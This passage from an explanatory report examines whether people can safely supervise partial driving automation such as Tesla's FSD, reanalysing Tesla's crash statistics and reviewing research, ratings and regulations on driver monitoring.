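| A person, in a Tesla with active safety systems | 2.03 million | 0.49 |
| A person, in a Tesla built before 2014 without them | 0.85 million | 1.18 |
| The average American driver, by Tesla's estimate | 0.66 million | 1.51 |

Tesla emphasises the ninefold gap in crash rates between FSD and the average American driver, but much of that gap comes from how it counts crashes. For its own cars, it counts crashes in which a restraint, such as an airbag, deploys. For the national average, Tesla says it uses a federal estimate of all vehicles involved in crashes where at least one had to be towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

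A Reuters investigation published in Carrier Management (2026) examined an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters, counting only crashes in which airbags deployed for both groups, and the figure fell to about three times as far. Benedetti warned that this still didn't show FSD was three times safer. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and newer cars of nearly every make have better safety equipment.

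Applying Benedetti's correction to the latest figures would cut the ninefold gap to a little under threefold. It would also imply that the average American vehicle travels about 2.2 million miles between airbag crashes, slightly further than a modern Tesla driven manually, which is strange because the average vehicle is three times as old. Tesla may be counting crashes that deployed other restraints, which the federal airbag figures leave out. Tesla owners may also be using FSD for the easy miles and driving the hard ones themselves, which would make their manual driving look worse than it is.

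### The same make of car, with FSD on and off

Comparing Teslas on FSD with Teslas driven by hand avoids most of the problems with using the national average. Koopman (2025) argued in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that manually driven Teslas were the right baseline for judging whether FSD makes driving safer. Using that baseline reduced a claimed sixfold advantage in the 2025 figures to 1.8-fold, before any other correction.

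Road type also affects crash rates. Interstates carried 26 per cent of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, which makes them about three times as safe per mile as other roads. Any system people use mostly on motorways will therefore look safe compared with an average for all driving. Noah Goodall's independent reanalysis of Tesla's older Autopilot figures, which Cicchino cites, adjusted for road type and found a smaller gap in crash rates than Tesla had reported.

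Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, separates the roads. These are major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025:

| Type of road | FSD on | Driven by hand, with active safety systems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Other main roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Busy urban roads | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
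| Local streets | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Motorways made up 63 per cent of the FSD miles but 46 per cent of the manual ones. Unadjusted for this difference, the rate of major collisions per mile was 61 per cent lower on FSD. At the manual rate for each type of road, the FSD miles would have included about 750 major collisions. The cars on FSD had 382, or 49 per cent fewer. The mix of roads explains part of the gap, but a large difference remains on every type of road.

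That remaining difference is the best evidence that driving with a monitored system may be safer than driving by hand, but it is far from proof because drivers decide when to switch FSD on. A driver who takes over in heavy rain adds some of the riskiest miles to the manual total, and Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust the figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from other owners. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's more recent hardware, while the manual group appears to include older ones.

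Differences like these can be large. On slow roads, the Nissans with partial automation in Cicchino's study ran into the car ahead 43 per cent less often than those without it, even though the system was probably off most of the time. A gap nearly as large as Tesla's can therefore arise with almost no contribution from automation. Tesla could reduce the uncertainty by comparing the same owners' crash rates when driving manually and when using FSD, on the same stretches of road and in similar weather.

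Figures from other regions also vary a lot. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in five European countries, Teslas on FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres by late August 2026, while those driven by hand had 627 in 1,296 million. Tesla reports this as 4.1 times fewer collisions, down from 5.2 in July, when it had less data. Allowing for the larger share of motorway driving with FSD reduces the figure to about 3.4, and with only 12 collisions the margin of error is wide. In Australia and New Zealand, where Tesla had more data, techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* (2026) reports a smaller advantage, with 40 per cent fewer collisions per kilometre. The regions differ in roads and software, and probably also in who uses FSD and when.

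### Which crashes count

Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla's method counts it as a manual-driving crash.

Koopman rightly objects that drivers can need more than five seconds to deal with something unexpected. But the five-second rule can't easily explain the whole gap between the FSD and manual crash rates. For it to do so, Tesla must have left out nearly as many FSD crashes as it counted, all with takeovers between 5 and 30 seconds before impact. If it had left out 100, adding them would still leave the FSD rate about 36 per cent below the manual rate, after allowing for the type of road.

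Koopman also points out that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be missing. This is a serious problem for comparisons with the national average, but it matters less for comparisons between Teslas, because it can happen whoever was driving. The missing crashes would still favour FSD if FSD crashes were more severe, and the published rates can't show whether they are, because Tesla doesn't report deaths separately. Koopman concludes that the figures show nothing useful about FSD's safety, which seems too harsh given the gap on each type of road. But the figures don't show that FSD reduces crashes, let alone by how much.

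Another of Tesla's findings conflicts with the simulator research on monitoring. Its cars detected 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per thousand motorway miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla takes this as evidence that FSD keeps drivers fresher, whereas Scanlon's drivers became drowsier when the car was in control. Tesla's drivers may differ from Scanlon's, or they may switch FSD on when they are less tired. The fatigue detector may also be less sensitive when the car is steering. Tesla says it uses the cabin camera to look for "fatigued driving patterns", and a tired person who isn't steering may show fewer of them.

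### What manufacturers report to NHTSA

Regulators can't use their own data to check Tesla's crash rates. When manufacturers report crashes to NHTSA, they don't have to say how many cars have partial automation or how far people drive with it on. NHTSA warns that it therefore hasn't adjusted the crash counts for either. In a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators urged the agency to collect mileage data, and IIHS has asked it to require mileage in a standard form. According to the letter, NHTSA describes its reporting programme as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records.

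NHTSA acknowledges that the counts also leave out crashes that manufacturers never hear about. Tesla routinely withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information, which the senators say no other company does.

Even a record number of crashes is hard to interpret without mileage. Tesla reported 207 crashes in May 2026, the most in any month, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. But FSD mileage on cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer grew about 4.5 times from 2024 to 2025, so the number of crashes could have risen while the rate fell.

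NHTSA also had four defect investigations of FSD and Autopilot open in May 2026, according to Carrier Management. The largest covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD detects when glare, dust or fog has blinded its cameras and warns the driver. Digital Trends (2026) reports that NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Another, begun in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a number of crashes. Both investigations concern f, the rate at which the automation fails.

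In a third investigation, NHTSA is examining whether a 2023 recall, which changed Autopilot's warnings to drivers, did enough to keep them attentive, since some cars crashed after receiving the update. Koopman notes that the agency is also looking into whether Tesla has under-reported crashes. The figures in the millions for these investigations are counts of cars with the system, not of crashes, and an open investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

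In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. If his account is right, both safeguards failed, since neither the car nor the driver responded to the cones, flares and flashing lights.

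### Monitoring and overload in the same data

None of these datasets compares monitoring with overloaded manual driving. Tesla groups attentive drivers, drowsy drivers and people using their phones together in its manual miles. Cicchino had no record of how busy the drivers were, and NHTSA doesn't have the mileage.

If a complex second task triples the risk of a crash, monitoring would be equally hazardous if it led to about three times as many crashes per mile as ordinary manual driving. In Tesla's figures, adjusted for road type, the crash rate with monitoring is about half that of manual driving, so Tesla's comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of about six for the two hazards to be equal. Easier driving conditions, careful owners and uncounted crashes could perhaps explain a factor of two, but six is much harder to believe. However, this indirect comparison covers only one company's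 system, and the threefold estimate is based mostly on near-crashes filmed about twenty years ago.

A low crash rate would not show that people monitor well, either. Tesla's motorway rate is 0.12 major collisions per million miles. If every one of those came from a missed failure, and s were 0.1, drivers would be missing one failure about every 850,000 miles. The crash rate would be the same whether the car failed every 8,500 miles and drivers caught 99 per cent of the failures, or it failed every 425,000 miles and drivers caught only half.

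To compare monitoring with overload directly, researchers would have to sort both the miles and the crashes by what the driver was doing. Filming volunteers would take too long, because at Tesla's latest manual rate, the two million miles of the 100-car study would include about one major collision. Carmakers with cabin cameras could compare drivers on FSD with people steering by hand while using a screen, across millions of cars. The cameras would be much less help in identifying drivers who keep their eyes on the road but have too much on their minds.

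## Can monitoring be made safer?

Several design changes have led drivers in experiments to look at the road more or respond to more hazards, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them lowers crash rates on public roads. The usual reply to the case against monitoring is that the design of today's cars is at fault and engineers can correct it, for example by having the car warn an inattentive driver sooner or leave the driver part of the steering. But better results in an experiment may not mean fewer crashes, because a driver can look straight at a hazard without responding to it, and a warning that works for half an hour on a test track may not work after a year of commuting.

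*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveys influential research on supervising automation, in cars and elsewhere, and sorts that research's recommendations into six areas.

| Solution area | What it could mean in a car | Share of studies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the monitoring role | Either the person drives or the car does, without supervision | Under 5 per cent |
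| 2. Reduce the role | Automation runs for shorter periods or in fewer situations | About 50 per cent |
| 3. Change how the role feels | Driver and car share the steering, or automation stays in the background | Under 20 per cent |
| 4. Shape the driver's behaviour | Training, rewards and penalties | About 50 per cent |
| 5. Support the driver's understanding | The car shows what it is doing and what it can't do | About 70 per cent or more |
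| 6. Use the surroundings | Help depends on the road and the traffic | About 70 per cent or more |

The percentages show how often researchers suggest each remedy, not how well it works. Few suggest avoiding the supervisory role, perhaps because researchers who study supervision tend to assume it is necessary.

### Leaving out the monitoring role

Banks and colleagues favoured taking the driver out altogether. That means going straight to SAE Level 4, where the car needs no human fallback in the conditions it was built for. Conditional automation removes only part of the problem, because the driver may still have to take over on request.

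Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, chose Level 4 after trying cars that a person had to monitor. In 2012, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, it lent automated cars to Google employees for the motorway part of their commute. The employees promised to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. By the company's account, one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that another had fallen asleep. The company said it dropped the idea because people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to take over, having lost track of what is happening around them.

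Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it described a few striking incidents without reporting how often its employees looked away. But the behaviour it described is much like what researchers have since seen in experiments.

The main drawback of this remedy is that drivers would have to wait for driverless cars. If Tesla's crash figures are even roughly right, some drivers are already safer with a system they must monitor than without one, and they would lose that benefit while they waited. The safety of driverless cars is also uncertain. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that they had covered only a fraction of the miles that people drive, and that a proper comparison could take several more years. In the meantime, drivers can have automatic emergency braking,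 which prevents many crashes without giving them anything to monitor.

### Shorter periods of automation

Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour's rest, so a car might keep its driver alert by handing back the driving from time to time. Cabrall and colleagues describe several laboratory experiments from the mid-1990s that tested this idea. In one, people monitored automation better after controlling the task by hand for a while. In another, control switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks at once.

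In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues compared a car that handed back control at fixed intervals with one that did so when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. People controlled the car better after the fixed intervals, probably because the other car handed back control when they knew least about the road. This result is about how well people steered after a takeover, not whether they noticed hazards while monitoring.

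A time limit on monitoring would probably have to be short. In Greenlee's second experiment, nearly all of the decline in detection came within the first twenty minutes, so a break every hour would come too late. A limit also would not stop a driver from choosing to look elsewhere, and neither BlueCruise crash followed a long period of automation.

### Sharing the steering

Under shared control, a motor in the steering wheel pushes gently towards the path the automation would follow. The driver can go along with the push or resist it, but has to keep steering. Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested this in a simulator and found that it improved safety and made steering steadier. They expected drivers who kept steering to stay more engaged than drivers who only monitored, but steadier steering doesn't show that the drivers noticed more hazards.

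Drivers may also come to rely on steering support. Petermeijer and colleagues found that drivers became complacent after using support that worked continuously, but not with support that acted only when the car strayed too far. Researchers who study this kind of shared control still disagree about its merits. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), one author argues that shared control could remedy the main pitfalls of automation, and another replies that it is better to trade control, with either the person or the car fully in charge at any moment.

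### Automation in reserve

In a more radical design, the person drives and the automation takes over when the person is distracted. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 91 students in a desktop simulator. A camera tracked the driver's eyes. When the driver looked away for three seconds, the car took over the steering and slowed down, and it returned control once the driver had looked at the road for four seconds. Other students supervised a car that drove itself, and a few drove with no automation.

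Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side. Each drive lasted under three minutes, and the driver came upon a fallen tree after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two.

By the camera's measure, students who supervised the car were distracted 75 per cent of the time. Students with the backup were distracted 54 per cent of the time, almost the same as in ordinary driving. The supervising students failed to respond to 31 per cent of the hazards, while those with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 per cent.

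Drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while drivers with no automation hit it in none of their 24, so the backup was less successful than those figures suggest. Cabrall and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to problems with the set-up. In 18 of them the system malfunctioned, for example by keeping control when the driver was attentive. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car.

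Setting the malfunctions aside is reasonable in a first test. The struggles for control are harder to set aside, because any car that takes over from a distracted driver has to return control when the driver looks up and sees a tree. The 3 and 31 per cent also come from different measurements. The researchers checked recordings of the steering and brakes for the supervising students, but for the others they relied partly on an experimenter's impression of whether the driver had noticed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people watch the road more when they have to drive, but it doesn't yet provide any that the backup prevents crashes.

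### Reminders and training

Carmakers have mostly chosen to warn drivers after their attention lapses. Of the seven manufacturers' systems that Cabrall and colleagues examined in about 2017, only General Motors' used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Most of the others relied on the steering wheel. Tesla's car first showed a message, beeped about 15 seconds later, and after 30 seconds locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The lock-out is a penalty, so it belongs with the fourth area.

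Researchers at Volvo Cars tested reminders in a series of test-track experiments published in 2018. For half an hour, 106 Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved round an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver behind had about three seconds before impact, a little less than the driver in the van example has before having to brake hard.

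The first 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car but no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group.

The other 76 drivers received a reminder when they looked away for too long, usually after 3.4 seconds. The reminders clearly improved their gaze. In the first group to get them, long glances away became less common and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But this time the car did not brake, and many drivers did not brake either.

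| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | To look at the road | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour lesson | To look at the road | 30 | 7 |
| Half-hour lesson | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Of the 21 drivers who hit the obstacle, 15 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Many of them said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with it, or had realised too late that it would not. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among the drivers who avoided the obstacle. Drivers had been told explicitly in the half-hour lesson that the car did not detect objects on the road, and had seen a video of a driver having to brake or steer round one. Even so, thirty minutes of faultless driving seems to have led some of them to believe that the car would detect objects.

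The most important finding of these experiments is that reminders based only on where drivers look can't correct a mistaken expectation. Looking away mattered too. Among the drivers who took the lesson, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash.

The crash rate of 28 per cent is much less informative. No one in the experiments drove manually, so we don't know how many drivers of an ordinary car would have hit a rubbish bag that appeared three seconds ahead. Because the car braked for everyone who had no reminders, we also can't tell whether the reminders prevented any crashes. Hitting a bag or a balloon on a test track is also fairly harmless, as some of the drivers pointed out.

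Holding the wheel made no reliable difference in the Volvo study, but it appeared to help in the Delft simulator. Students supervising the car with a hand on the wheel failed to respond to 4 of 26 hazards, compared with 12 of 26 for students with their hands off. The two groups looked away about equally often. Perhaps a hand on the wheel reminds a distracted person that they are responsible for steering, but adds little for someone who is already watching the road and expects the car to act. This explanation is tentative because each group had only 13 students and all of the difference came from the first hazard.

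Experiencing a failure might correct drivers' expectations better than a lesson does. In Young's simulator experiment, most drivers who had met one automation failure responded to the next. At Volvo, however, the 16 drivers who had read the manual also felt the car drift out of its lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five hit the bag fifteen minutes later. People who learn that a car can drift out of its lane may not infer that it can also miss an obstacle.

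Norman has proposed making the car feel less capable than it is. It would steer precisely but feel loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then take more care. This addresses the right problem, since drivers overestimate the car, but it could annoy people into switching the system off.

### Requests to look up

A car can also signal the driver to watch the road before a takeover is needed. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, tested such requests on 41 people in a simulator. The car displayed a request to look at the road 12 seconds before it reached a zebra crossing. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. On other drives, the same people received only the takeover request.

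In a simulator, the early request drew drivers' eyes to the road, and they then responded better to the hazard when they took over. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the car.

Two of Lu's other experiments help to explain why. In one, 34 people watched clips of traffic and then tried to reconstruct the scene. They counted the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to a length of between 7 and 12 seconds. In the other, people who watched a dangerous scene for nine seconds chose the right manoeuvre only 75 per cent of the time. Five seconds is therefore a short time to understand a road from scratch, and the early request more than doubled the time available.

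The technique suits conditional automation best, because drivers are allowed to look away until the car prompts them to watch the road. It also requires the car to identify where trouble is likely. A digital map can show a zebra crossing or a blind bend, but not a van that broke down two minutes ago. If nine in ten requests are followed by no hazard, drivers may learn to ignore them, and a short simulator session can't show whether they will.

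The same idea can make warnings less annoying if the car reacts to a glance away only when the road makes it risky. In one version of the Delft backup, the car took over only if the driver was distracted and the car was about to leave the road or hit something. With this version, the car drove itself 17 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent, and drivers liked it better. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that this did not harm safety, because the cars spent no more time off the road.

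The collision counts are a reason for more caution. Drivers hit the obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters when the car took the road into account, and in 12 of 52 when it reacted only to their eyes. Malfunctions may explain some of that gap, and the cars that reacted to every long glance were also travelling more slowly. Still, a system that waits for signs of danger has less time to respond.

### Ratings and rules

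IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. Its engineers covered the camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and ignored the warnings to test how the cars responded. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) lists one of 14 systems as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor.

To meet the requirements for reminders, a car must warn an inattentive driver in two ways, such as by sight and sound, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds it must add another kind of warning or begin to slow down. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must be slowing down by 35 seconds. It must also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

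These times work better for a driver who is asleep or ill than for one who is reading a message. At 60 mph a car travels about 270 metres in 10 seconds, but the driver in the van example has less than four seconds to react. Ford's systems met every requirement for reminders, although the Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall. Warnings had not kept the San Antonio driver, who was also in a Mach-E, watching the road.

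IIHS also wants the automation to stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, because drivers learn to keep their hands still if steering switches the system off. This is a modest form of shared control, and most of the 14 systems had it. Harkey thought the other faults were easy to fix, since at least one car did well in each category. But IIHS has not shown that cars with better safeguards crash less, and its view of the automation itself is unsettled. Harkey said in 2024 that there was little evidence of a safety benefit. In June 2026, the institute's head of vehicle research told Motor1 that its data showed no benefit. A month later, Harkey told WTOP that such systems can have one, though he still worried about distraction.

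Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving since 2020. It scores how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and counts only the lower of the two, so a carmaker can't earn a better grade by adding automation that makes drivers less attentive. In the first round, Tesla's Model 3 scored very well on assistance but received only a moderate grade, because it did little to keep drivers engaged.

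Ratings are voluntary, but Europe also has binding rules. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which include partial automation. The car must check that the driver is engaged, make its warnings more urgent if the driver isn't, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. EU law also requires new cars to warn distracted drivers whether or not any automation is on. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come after the driver has looked down for about three and a half seconds, sooner than in the Fords that crashed.

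The United States has no comparable requirement for partial automation. In April, the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking for one, but did not specify how long a driver may look away before the car must give a warning. The guidelines it wants from the transport department would cover "promoting driver engagement by design", which could mean shared steering as well as warnings. The NTSB can only recommend these changes, and it asked for replies within 90 days.

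NHTSA's *Assessment of Contextual Driver Monitoring Systems (DMS)* (2026), a notice published in June, proposes a simulator study of 48 people. Half would have an ordinary driver monitoring system, and half would have one that also tracks heart rate, the car's movements and whether the driver has looked at a hazard. Each person would make four ten-minute drives while reading numbers aloud from a tablet, and on the last drive would have to act to avoid a crash.

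National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) presents the study as a step towards the drunk-driving technology that Congress ordered in 2021, although all participants must be sober. Comments closed on 10 August 2026. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office before it can start the study, and there is no public sign yet that the study has begun.

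The study will probably show more about what drivers will tolerate than about crashes. Even if 12 of the 24 people with the ordinary system crashed on the last drive and only 6 of the 24 with the new one did, the difference could be due to chance. The plan also doesn't mention partial automation, so participants would apparently be steering for themselves.

A second planned study, NHTSA's *Driver Monitoring System (DMS) in SAE L2 Driver Support Systems* (2025), is closer to the question. It would put 120 drivers in partially automated cars on roads around Phoenix for 55 minutes each and record where they look. In April 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it would submit this study for approval too. The study could show which systems keep drivers' eyes on a real road for most of an hour, but 120 drives of that length are far too few to measure crash rates.
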